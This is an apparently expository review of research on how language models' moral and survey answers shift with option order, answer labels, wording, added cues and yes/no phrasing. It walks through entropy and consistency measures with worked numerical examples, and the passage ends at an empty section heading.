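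With the options in their usual order, the entropy of the base models' answers differed much more between models than between questions, and larger models had higher entropy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then asked each question with the options in many orders, always keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They compared how often each model chose "A" with the rate expected from an unbiased model. All the models had a substantial bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer gave nearly all their probability to one letter.

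When the researchers averaged over the orders of the answer options, the base models' answers were almost uniform on every question, even when asked whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people in the census answered no. The trend with model size also disappeared.

The near-uniform averages probably had different causes in small and large models. A small model that nearly always picks "A" chooses each answer equally often when the order varies, so it resembles the slot-following model. The larger base models spread their answers more evenly within a single order, so they were closer to undecided, although they too had some bias towards "A". The average alone would not have shown this difference, but the researchers also recorded which letters the models chose.

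These results also changed how one could interpret earlier research, which had found that base models' opinions most resembled those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, in the surveys used, these groups' answers were the most evenly spread across the options within their categories of income, ideology and religion, so a program that chose at random would resemble them too. GPT-4 was the model closest to the census data, but even its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

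Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, varied more between questions in that study, though their answers usually didn't get closer to the census. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a later study that asked models to pick numbers, partly supports this. In all 15 usable pairs of models, the instruction-tuned model gave less uniform answers. So the near-uniform census results are a poor guide to what a current chat model will do.

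Changes in wording can also make a model look uncertain on average. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers put each open-ended survey question to each model 200 times. When they asked Qwen2.5 7B for an occupation with a fixed prompt, the entropy of its answers was 1.05 bits (converted from the paper's units). It rose to 2.76 bits when each call used one of ten paraphrases at random, but only to 1.27 bits when just the spaces and punctuation changed. The extra variety from paraphrasing probably came from the model settling on different answers for different wordings. In the terms used above, this would be mutual information between the wording and the answer, but someone who saw only the pooled answers might take it for indecision. The effect was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, and on one of its five questions the paraphrases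 slightly reduced the variety.

### Does added noise make a model's judgement more human?

Kwon and colleagues then tried to make the models less certain by using dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use dropout during training, but Kwon and colleagues applied it while the models were answering. They randomly removed 5% or 10% of the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.

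Total entropy and mutual information rose, while conditional entropy hardly changed. The paper also measures the distance between each model's nine moral effects and the human averages, using the square root of the summed squared differences. Dropout of 10% brought 24 of the 32 models closer to the human averages, moved 7 further away and left one unchanged. Qwen3 1.7B improved the most, with its distance falling from 1.81 to 1.30. The paper presents this as evidence that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human moral preferences.

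The distance can shrink without the model's judgement improving. Suppose people's effect on some dimension is +0.3 and a model's is +0.8. Halving the model's effect to +0.4 reduces the difference from 0.5 to 0.1. If the model's effect was −0.4, halving it to −0.2 reduces the difference from 0.7 to 0.5, although the effect still has the wrong sign. Noise that moves every effect towards zero can therefore reduce the distance for any model whose preferences are too strong or the opposite of people's. Kwon and colleagues don't report the distance for a model that answers at random, which would show how much of the improvement noise could explain.

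Two findings are consistent with this kind of shrinkage. Dropout could make the match with people worse on age and species, where shrinking a model's effects would be expected to do harm because people's preferences in the Moral Machine were among the strongest. In a separate check, three people answered 100 questions without knowing which version of Qwen3 1.7B had produced which answers. With dropout, the mean squared error between the model and the people's average choices fell from 0.369 to 0.263. But if choices count as 0 or 1, a model that gave 0.5 for every question would have an error of at most 0.25, lower than either version's.

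Shrinkage isn't the whole explanation. If dropout had simply made the models less sure about each dilemma, conditional entropy should have risen, and it didn't. The models became harder to predict across dilemmas, but on average they were about as sure of each answer as before, so "reducing confidence" is a questionable description of what dropout did. The models whose mutual information rose most also tended to move closest to people, while changes in total or conditional entropy were not significantly associated with the improvement.

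One possible explanation is that dropout weakened the model's preference for one slot. For example, a model might give Case 1 a probability of 98% in every dilemma without dropout. With dropout, it might do so in only 80% of dilemmas and give Case 2 a probability of 98% in the rest. When choices are coded by slot, total entropy would rise from 0.14 to 0.75 and mutual information from 0 to 0.60, while conditional entropy would stay at 0.14. Kwon and colleagues observed the same pattern.

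A weaker tendency to choose by position could also explain the smaller distances from people's preferences. Kwon and colleagues measured those distances on a separate set of 10,000 scenarios, following Takemoto's set-up. If the imbalance in that set-up carried over, a weaker lean towards one case would remove some of the false moral preferences. Qwen3 8B, for example, tended to save the smaller group without dropout. Adding dropout moved it towards saving the larger group and shrank its apparent biases on fitness, gender and status. With that imbalance, a lean towards Case 2 would have produced the original preference for smaller groups. Choosing less by position would be an improvement, but it wouldn't mean that the model weighed lives any better.

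Noise may also have inflated the mutual information directly. Dropout removes a different random set of weights on each run, and Kwon and colleagues don't say whether they averaged several runs of each dilemma. If they scored each dilemma once, random differences between runs would be counted as differences between dilemmas. For example, suppose noise raises an undecided model's log-odds by 1 in half the dilemmas and lowers it by 1 in the others. The mutual information would be 0.16 bits even though the dilemmas' content had no effect.

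Kwon and colleagues repeated the alignment test with "Option A" and "Option B" in place of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the improvements mostly remained, though for Llama 3.2 3B the reduction in distance shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. This changed the labels but not the order of the options. Asking every dilemma in both orders, with and without dropout, would show whether dropout made the models depend less on an option's position. Kwon and colleagues warn that a better alignment score doesn't guarantee a better match with human preferences, and they question whether a machine should copy human choices at all. They add that more variable choices could be undesirable where the stakes are high.

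### Firm choices that cancel out

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which firm choices averaged close to 50 percent. The researchers asked five models, with and without reasoning, which of two groups they would prefer to save from death. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness, and each had one to ten members. The researchers tried every combination of sizes, gave each group each size equally often, and asked every question in both orders.

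With reasoning, the models saved the larger group 97% of the time. Because each demographic group was the larger one equally often, saving the larger group pushes the demographic averages towards 50%. On average, the models chose their favoured group 55% of the time with reasoning and 67% without it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning saved women in 51% of its choices between men and women, but it almost always saved the larger group. It refused mostly when the groups were the same size, and sometimes explained that it wouldn't choose on gender alone.

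GPT-5.2 consistently follows a rule that ignores gender, even though its choices look divided when averaged over gender. Firm choices that cancel out can therefore reflect impartiality rather than confusion or bias when another factor, such as the number of lives, decides each case.

### When a neutral model responds unevenly to opposite cues

The main purpose of the audit was to test how a hint in the prompt affects a 50% result. Blandfort and colleagues added a short cue in favour of one group, then the matching cue in favour of the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name. In other cues, they mentioned a survey, told the model that it belonged to one of the groups, or gave three examples in which the favoured group was chosen despite being smaller.

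Each condition combined a model, a demographic contrast and a type of cue. It counted as neutral if the model's choices without a cue were not detectably different from 50%. In 44.4% of the 135 neutral conditions, the two opposite cues had significantly different effects on the log-odds, and the share was still 43.0% after correcting for the large number of tests. Under a stricter definition of neutrality, which required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between 45% and 55%, the share was 43.7%.

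This is more than we would expect from an undecided model. If opposite cues add and subtract the same amount of log-odds, an undecided model moves equally far in both directions. So does a slot-following model, once the tester averages over both orders. A divided model can respond unevenly even when the cues are equally strong. Suppose its log-odds of choosing X are +5 in 40% of the dilemmas and −1.6 in the rest, so that it chooses X 50% of the time on average. A cue that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the average to 76%, because it reverses the weaker choices. The opposite cue lowers it only to 40%, because the strong choices hardly move.

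In some of the results, though, the two cues can't have been equal and opposite. With its reasoning off and no cue, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to save men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male made no difference, but telling it that it was female led it to save women 99% of the time. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, both cues shifted the choice in the same direction. The model had to decide which patients to treat first after an accident, and without a cue it put those who had walked from a bus terminal ahead of those from a private ambulance 47% of the time. This rose to 81% when the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred the walking patients, and to 88% when it said that the chief preferred the ambulance patients.

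Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such changes. Across all conditions in the main test, adding a cue shifted the choice rate by an average of 15 percentage points, while repeating the prompts without a cue changed it by an average of 1.1. So a model can be neutral on a question without a cue and still favour one group in many of the prompts that people would write.

A cue adds content, so a model may treat the two versions differently because of a rule about the cue itself rather than a hidden preference it had all along. In their reasoning, the models often wrote that they were resisting discrimination, which would lead them to accept a request to favour a disadvantaged group and reject the opposite request. Blandfort and colleagues describe their audit as a test of how models choose under pressure, not a direct measurement of values. The 135 conditions also overlap, because several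 types of cue share the same baseline for a given model and contrast.

The result was weaker on other tests. On questions about social stereotypes, 39.3% of the neutral conditions were asymmetric, or 28.6% after the correction, but there were only 28 such conditions. On everyday dilemmas, the share was 8.8%, or 3.4% after the correction. Neutrality is harder to define for the dilemmas because the two options involve different values rather than interchangeable groups.

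Some of the sensitivity may be a form effect. In a control experiment, Blandfort and colleagues replaced the survey about whom people preferred to save with one that found that one group listened to more jazz than the other. For most models, irrelevant sentences like this had less than half the effect of the real cues. But for Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, the jazz sentence shifted the log-odds by about 2.9 on average, compared with 1.6 for the survey about saving lives.

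## Moral dilemmas asked in several equivalent forms

Presenting a dilemma's options in both orders shows whether the order decides the answer, but a question's form can vary in other ways too. A tester can ask the model to give a letter, copy out the action it prefers, or answer yes or no. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) combined all three forms in a test called MoralChoice. Other researchers have since reused its dilemmas and measures.

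Each MoralChoice dilemma describes a situation and two possible actions. In the 687 clear dilemmas, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, one action is plainly better. Three people checked each of these, and at least two had to agree. In the 680 ambiguous dilemmas, neither action is clearly better. In one, a friend addicted to gambling is about to squander all their money, and you can freeze their account or let them gamble. Language models wrote most of the dilemmas, and the researchers themselves judged which ones were ambiguous.

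They put the dilemmas to 28 models, using three question templates:

- A/B prints the actions as options A and B and asks for a letter.
- Repeat lists the actions without letters and asks the model to repeat one of them exactly.
- Compare asks whether the model prefers one action over the other, yes or no.

Each dilemma had six forms, made from three templates with two answer orders each. The researchers sampled each form at temperature 1, ten times for the ambiguous dilemmas and five times for the clear ones.

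### Measuring consistency on one dilemma

Suppose an imaginary model chooses to freeze the friend's account this often:

| Template | Freezing comes first | Freezing comes second |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | 90% | 20% |
| Repeat | 80% | 70% |
| Compare | 90% | 10% |

Scherrer and colleagues summarise such answers with four measures:

- The marginal action likelihood is the average over the six forms, here 60%.
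- The marginal action entropy is the entropy of that average, here 0.97 bits.
- The average question-form-specific action entropy is the mean of the six separate entropies, here 0.62 bits. It measures how unsure the model is within a single form.
- Question-form consistency is 1 minus the average distance between each form's probability and the overall average.

For a form with probability p and an overall average m, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

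p log₂(p/m) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

For the A/B form with freezing second, p is 0.2 and m is 0.6, which gives 0.48 bits. The average over all six forms is 0.35 bits, so the consistency is 0.65. That average equals 0.97 minus 0.62, and it is the mutual information between the form of the question and the answer.

A model that chose freezing 60% of the time in every form would have the same marginal likelihood and marginal entropy, but a consistency of 1.

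The measures need samples at a temperature above zero. At temperature zero, the entropy within each form is zero, so all the marginal entropy counts as inconsistency, even when the options are nearly tied. Scherrer and colleagues also recorded 50% for any form to which a model gave no valid answer, which makes a refusal look like indecision.

### What the 2023 and 2024 models did

On the clear dilemmas, most of the 28 models strongly favoured the action that people had preferred. On the ambiguous ones, most gave each action a marginal likelihood near 50%. Seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, were more decisive, with an average entropy equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20.

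Six small models were unusually uncertain even on clear dilemmas, for two reasons. OpenAI's Ada, Babbage and Curie were fairly certain within each form, but their answers changed with the order of the actions and with the template. The smallest Flan-T5 and two small Bloomz models were unsure within each form and gave similar probabilities across forms.

The models' consistency changed little between the two sets, although we might expect it to be lower on ambiguous dilemmas, where near-ties should be more common. The measure may be partly responsible, because it falls very little when a model's preference reverses near an even split. If a model chooses an action 60% of the time in one form and 40% in another, its more likely answer changes, but its consistency is still 0.97. Small samples also distort the comparison. A model with a true probability of 50% in all six forms is unaffected by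 the form, but it would score about 0.94 with ten samples per form and 0.86 with five.

*Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) counted reversals directly. The researchers put the MoralChoice dilemmas to 12 models and recorded only the top answer. They swapped the texts, the letters or the whole lines, as Wei and colleagues did with exam questions. On average, models kept the same action after a swap in 84.8% of clear dilemmas and 60.7% of ambiguous ones, compared with 50% expected from random choice. This result fits the near-tie account better than the 2023 result does.

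The labels also mattered. The table shows GPT-3.5's consistency, averaged over the three swaps. Without letters, the model had to repeat its chosen action.

| Labels | Clear dilemmas | Ambiguous dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 78.3% | 53.9% |
| C and D | 43.0% | 68.8% |
| None | 96.9% | 71.6% |

Changing the letters to C and D made GPT-3.5 more consistent on ambiguous dilemmas but much less consistent on clear ones. The simple additive model could explain a score below 50% on clear dilemmas, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Suppose the model prefers the better action by 1 logit, and that being second and being labelled D each add 1 logit to an option. If the better action comes first, as option C, the worse action gets both additions and the model chooses it. Swapping only the letters, or moving whole lines, gives each action one addition, so the model chooses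 the better action. Swapping the texts gives the better action both additions, so the model chooses it then too. All three swaps therefore change the original answer.

Llama 2 13B tended to choose "B" on ambiguous dilemmas, however the options were arranged. Its consistency was therefore almost 80 points higher when the options swapped places but kept their letters than when only the letters were swapped. Wei and colleagues had found the same preference for a letter in this model on two-option questions.

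Zhou and colleagues also propose a corrected consistency score, which raises or lowers each of the three scores according to how much they differ. They set the strength of the correction themselves, and the corrected score doesn't show which action a model would have chosen without the biases.

The models in both studies are now several generations old, so these results show what can go wrong but provide little evidence of how often it happens today.

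### Newer models are more decisive

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated the test on 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas to each model in the same six forms, sampling each form ten times. They switched off the models' reasoning for the main results, but switching it on made little difference.

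The 2023 models had clustered near 50%, but most of the newer ones favored one option. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the moral rule in question was below 50%. Most developers' newer releases followed the rules more than their older ones did, often with less than a 25% probability of breaking them.

Always choosing the option in the same position can't explain averages this low, since it would give 50%. With six equally weighted forms, an average below 25% means that at most two forms can favour breaking the rule, because three forms above 50% would push the average over 25%. If the average is below about 8%, no form can favour breaking the rule.

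The comparison with 2023 is less exact because the two studies tested different models. Sauter and Schirmer also kept only dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the rule, which may have removed some of the more balanced ones. All but one of their models were trained on data from after MoralChoice was published, so they could have seen the dilemmas, although Sauter and Schirmer found no sign of widespread discussion of them online. The trend from older to newer releases within their study is stronger evidence, because all the models faced the same dilemmas.

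### Boundary mass

Sauter and Schirmer mainly studied how morally relevant details change a model's choice. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The researchers changed the hostages to "your family", described the hostages' screams, or spelled out the deaths that killing the leader could prevent. Most such changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

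They also define a flip rate, the share of dilemmas in which the new detail changes the likelier action after averaging over the six forms. Unlike the flip rates for reordered options, it measures a response to content. But it has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many dilemmas were close to an even split before the detail was added.

Suppose a detail makes two models 10 percentage points more likely to break the rule in every dilemma. This changes which action is more likely only in dilemmas where the model's original probability of breaking the rule was between 40% and 50%. If 30% of the dilemmas fall in that range for one model and 5% for the other, their flip rates will be 30% and 5%, even though the detail affected both models equally.

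Sauter and Schirmer therefore define boundary mass, the share of dilemmas whose original probability lies within a set distance of 50%, such as 10 points (40% to 60%). A high flip rate may mean only that the model was nearly undecided if boundary mass is also high, but it means that the new detail reversed firmer preferences if boundary mass is low.

Sampling noise adds to the flips near the 50% boundary. If a model has a 45% probability of choosing an option in every form of a dilemma, two separate sets of 60 answers will fall on opposite sides of 50% about a third of the time.

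Boundary mass also distinguishes a model that is near 50% on every dilemma from one that makes firm choices in both directions. But it can't distinguish an undecided model from one that chooses by slot, because both average 50% over the forms. To tell these two apart, the tester also needs the question-form consistency or the separate results for each form. Recording refusals as 50%, which Sauter and Schirmer do as well, can also raise the boundary mass. Most of their models refused or gave invalid answers less than 5% of the time, but the rate for Llama 2 7B was much higher.

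### Everyday disputes retold and reformatted

The six forms of MoralChoice change the question but not the description of the dilemma. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) changed the description too. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

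Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three versions made surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a minor sentence, two changed the point of view, and six added persuasive remarks, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The four models gave 129,156 judgments on the rewritten posts at a temperature of 0.4.

The verdict changed in 7.5% of cases after surface edits, 10.8% after persuasive remarks and 24.3% after changes of point of view. The researchers ran each original post three times to estimate how much the verdicts vary by chance. A model's three verdicts were not all the same for 4% to 13% of posts. The table gives the results by model, in percent. Its last two columns come from a separate test of the prompt's format.

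| Model | Original post, three runs disagree | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the models' ordinary disagreement with themselves. But the two figures measure different things. The disagreement rate counts a post if any of three runs differs, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of the three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, the chance that one more run departs from the majority is only a third to two thirds of the disagreement rate. For GPT-4.1, that is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% after surface edits.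 By this calculation, surface edits had a small effect on every model except perhaps DeepSeek. Some of it may have been legitimate, since a removed sentence can matter. In a post about body image, one edit deleted the narrator's height and weight.

The much larger effect of point of view is also hard to interpret. The original posts were already in the first person, and one of the two rewrites kept the first person and mainly removed the references to Reddit. That rewrite still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. The researchers also gave the models different instructions and answer labels for these versions. The narrator's point of view therefore probably explains only part of the 24.3%. The rest could come from the labels, the instructions or the loss of the forum's vocabulary.

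Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. Verdicts that blamed no one were the least stable, though the paper gives their flip rate as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another.

### Does variation between runs predict flips?

If near-ties cause most flips, a model whose verdict varies on the original post should also change it more often after an edit. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 original posts 15 times. They calculated the entropy of the verdicts in 14 of the runs, scaled so that an even spread over the five verdicts would give 1. They then compared the verdicts on the edited posts with those from the remaining run.

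Posts with higher entropy had more flips. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. Depending on the model, the fitted curves predict a flip in 15% to 25% of cases at an entropy of 0.05 and in 35% to 55% at 0.4.

However, chance alone could produce much of this relation. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two verdicts. Two independent answers from such a model differ 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 46% of the time, even when the prompt stays the same. At an entropy of 0.05, the split is about 98.5 to 1.5, and two answers differ only 3% of the time. So the flips that chance can't explain are mostly in posts where the verdict had seemed nearly certain.

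The low temperature may have made some verdicts look firmer than they were. At 0.4, a logit gap of 1 gives the more likely of two verdicts 92% of the probability. Even an arbitrary verdict can come out the same on every run. Variation between runs is therefore a useful warning, but a lack of it doesn't show that a verdict would stay the same if the dilemma were asked in a different form.

### Changing the order and place of the instructions

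With the normal prompt, the models gave their verdict first and their explanation second. In one alternative, they had to explain first. In another, the researchers moved the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions. On 100 unedited posts, the first change altered 22.8% of verdicts and the second altered 22.5%.

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of a model that is consistent across identical runs but sensitive to format. It had the lowest disagreement between identical runs, 3.9%, but changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved. The instructions in the system message also defined the verdicts more briefly, so their position wasn't the only difference.

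Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that prompt format matters more than any other factor they tested. However, they tested format changes on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, and the same changes would probably have flipped fewer verdicts in the full set. The most stable verdict, which blamed only the other party, made up 55.6% of verdicts in the full set but only a quarter of GPT-4.1's verdicts in the sample, so the sample overrepresented unstable verdicts.

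The largest change came from giving the models the post with no instructions. A second model sorted their free-form replies into the five verdicts, and 55% of the verdicts differed from the originals. Some of these differences are probably sorting errors, because the sorting model agreed with human raters on only about half of the replies the raters checked. It agreed with them much more often on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict.

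Reasoning before the answer didn't remove the effect. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the special sample. The three whose reasoning was visible tended to re-check their conclusions on the same disputes. Where they re-checked in every format, their verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they never re-checked. This supports the idea that long deliberation is partly a sign of a difficult choice.

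### Does an average over forms describe a preference?

Each form may add its own distortion to a stable preference, in which case averaging over the forms would remove the distortions. The best evidence from MoralChoice is that GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models had similar average preferences on the ambiguous dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. For example, all four averaged at least 75% for refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Models that chose only by an option's position would not be expected to agree on particular dilemmas. However, Scherrer and colleagues calculated these correlations only for models that were already fairly certain and consistent. The models were also all given the same descriptions, so their agreement could reflect a similar response to the wording of a dilemma, which averaging over the six forms doesn't remove.

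The other view is that the average doesn't describe any answer the model would give. The imaginary model in the gambling dilemma averages 60% for freezing the account, but none of its six forms gives 60%. Someone who asked "Do you prefer freezing the account over letting your friend gamble?" would get a yes 90% of the time. They would get a yes just as often with the actions reversed, which would favour letting the friend gamble. Scherrer and colleagues accept that a model that is certain within each form but inconsistent between forms is hard to interpret.

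Which view is right depends partly on what the tester averages over. Averaging the log-odds over both orders of the options can cancel a model's bias toward one position, because swapping the options reverses the effect of that bias. But switching between the A/B, Repeat and Compare forms, or between first-person and third-person accounts, doesn't produce such a reversal. Averaging over them gives a mean for that particular set of forms, and their effects may not cancel.

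For many dilemmas, the disagreement between forms matters little. When a newer model's average is below 8% or above 92%, the model favours the same action in all six forms, so the average also describes what it does in each one. When the average is closer to 50%, the favoured action can differ between forms, and the average depends on which forms the tester includes. The imaginary model would average 55% with the A/B template alone, 75% with Repeat and 50% with Compare. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all their forms equally, but they point out that the right weights depend on how people would actually ask, which is hard to establish.

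## Questions that ask for approval or opposition

Many moral tests describe one course of action and ask for a yes or a no. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models' moral choices can change when the tester rewords the question so that yes and no swap meanings. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering no to both means staying on the call in the first version and leaving it in the second.

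*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. Both faced 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people did.

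Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, tested for a preference for answering "no". Reversing the question separates this bias from a preference for inaction, because a model that always prefers inaction says no to leaving a meeting and yes to staying in it. Most of the models leaned towards no in both versions, so their decision depended on how the question was worded. People showed no such bias. 404 Media reports that, on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average yes–no difference was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was an exception to the lean towards no.

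In a fourth study, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. However, they compared only one family of models, and some newer chat models lean towards yes.

### Three reasons for the same "no"

Suppose a tester asks a model whether it approves of a course of action, then whether it opposes it. Both questions end with "Answer only with yes or no", and the model answers "no" both times. It may favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning, or whichever option comes last. Or it may tend to reject what a question proposes, however the answers are worded.

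A model may choose "no" because of the word itself, its position or the verdict it expresses, and comparing the two questions shows only the combined effect. The right remedy depends on the cause. Printing "no or yes" in half the prompts cancels a position effect but not a preference for the word. Replacing the words with letters removes that preference, but a tendency to reject would remain.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to separate the three. This single-author preprint uses 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang ran most of the models at several reasoning settings, for 23 configurations in total. The 20 dilemmas come from Cheung and colleagues' materials, but the main analysis uses only 18 because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

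### Four versions of one question

In each dilemma, one course causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. In a dilemma about assisted suicide, for example, the first course is to allow it. Huang's basic design has questions about approval and opposition, with the answer options in both orders. The percentages in this table are for an imaginary model.

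| Question | Answers printed as | Answer that allows it | How often the model allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of allowing it? | yes or no | yes | 20% |
| Do you oppose allowing it? | yes or no | no | 90% |
| Do you approve of allowing it? | no or yes | yes | 40% |
| Do you oppose allowing it? | no or yes | no | 70% |

Write p₊ for the probability that the model allows assisted suicide when "yes" is the answer that allows it, and p₋ for the probability when "no" is. Huang combines them in two ways:

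- the symmetric part, z = p₊ + p₋ − 1, estimates the model's stance;
- the antisymmetric part, b = p₊ − p₋, measures the form effect.

Both z and b run from −1 to +1. A positive z means the model favours allowing assisted suicide, and a positive b means it leans towards answering "yes". With "yes" printed first, z is 0.20 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.10 and b is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70, so the model leans slightly towards allowing assisted suicide and strongly towards answering "no".

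When "no" is printed first, z stays at 0.10, but b changes from −0.70 to −0.30. Reversing the print order reverses the position effect but not the word effect. The word effect is therefore the mean of the two values of b, −0.50. The position effect in the original order is half their difference, −0.20, which is a pull towards the option printed last. Because this calculation applies the two-term model of preference and slot pull to probabilities, z understates a preference when the form effect is large.

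The word effect combines a pull towards the word "yes" with a pull towards affirming. To separate them, Huang used neutral labels, telling the model, for example, to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Varying the question, the meaning of the letters and the print order gives eight prompts. Any pull that remains when all three are balanced is towards the affirmative verdict itself. Huang calls this verdict attachment. A model with strong verdict attachment would often say both that it approves of a course of action and that it opposes it.

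### A pull towards a word and a pull towards a verdict

The table shows results for three models with reasoning switched off. Positive values are pulls towards "yes", the first-printed option or the affirmative verdict. Luna's position effect is the combined effect minus its word effect.

| Model | Combined effect, "yes" printed first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
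| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A combined effect of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said yes to fewer than 5% of the questions on average, whether they asked about approval or opposition. With "no" printed first, the effect would be −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49, or about 25% yes. The exact size is uncertain because Huang counts only complete sets of matching answers that the software could read, which left 42.6% of the planned sets for this model.

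Someone who is torn can say no to both questions without being inconsistent, since they may neither approve of a course nor oppose it. But if that were the reason for Sonnet 4.5's answers, it should also have picked the letter that meant no to each question, and its lean towards rejection disappeared with letters. Huang also points to GPT-5.4-mini, which was close to undecided on almost as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5 but had a word effect of only −0.03. However, the letter result covers only 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and with the labels 1 and 2 there was a small lean of −0.13 towards rejection.

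The letters also introduced a bias. Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.40 towards "B", much like the letter preferences in exams, and Claude Opus 5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.32. Switching from words to letters without balancing the letters would therefore have replaced one form effect with another.

Luna said yes about 46% of the time, so it would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions. But when it answered with letters, it gave the affirmative answer in about 71% of cases. The pull appeared at all three reasoning settings with every set of labels for which Huang ran the full design, not just "A" and "B". It ranged from +0.16 to +0.42.

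Huang describes this pull as hidden beneath the near-zero yes–no result. For that to be true, Luna must also have a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" that cancels it. Alternatively, the pull may arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a code, so a plain yes/no test correctly shows no pull. The results don't settle which explanation is correct, and the practical advice depends on the answer. If the first is correct, a tester who uses yes and no gets a fair average by luck, whereas if the second is correct, the problem comes from using letters as answers.

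The affirmative pull also depends on how the tester reverses the question. The "approve" and "oppose" versions differ by one word, whereas Cheung and colleagues had rewritten the whole question so that "yes" stood for the other course of action. When Huang did the same for Luna, the affirmative pull with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and its 95% interval included zero. The word effect grew from −0.03 to −0.29, so Luna now leaned towards "no", as the two Claude models did. The rewritten questions strengthened that lean in the Claude models, with combined effects of −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.94 for Haiku 4.5. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to questions about approving and opposing, not a general habit of agreeing.

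The other models varied. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled Luna, with affirmative pulls of +0.26 and +0.32 at its two reasoning settings and small combined effects. Both Gemini models favoured the first-printed answer in the yes/no questions, whereas every sizeable position effect among the Claude models favoured the last. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small effects of any kind.

Huang reports 276 separate effects across the 23 configurations. For 139 of them, the 95% interval excludes zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance alone. Every configuration has at least one such effect, and 20 of the 23 still do after correcting for the number of tests and leaving out very small effects. Collecting more answers to the same dilemmas wouldn't narrow the intervals much, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having only 18 dilemmas.

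### Why the effect disappears on decided questions

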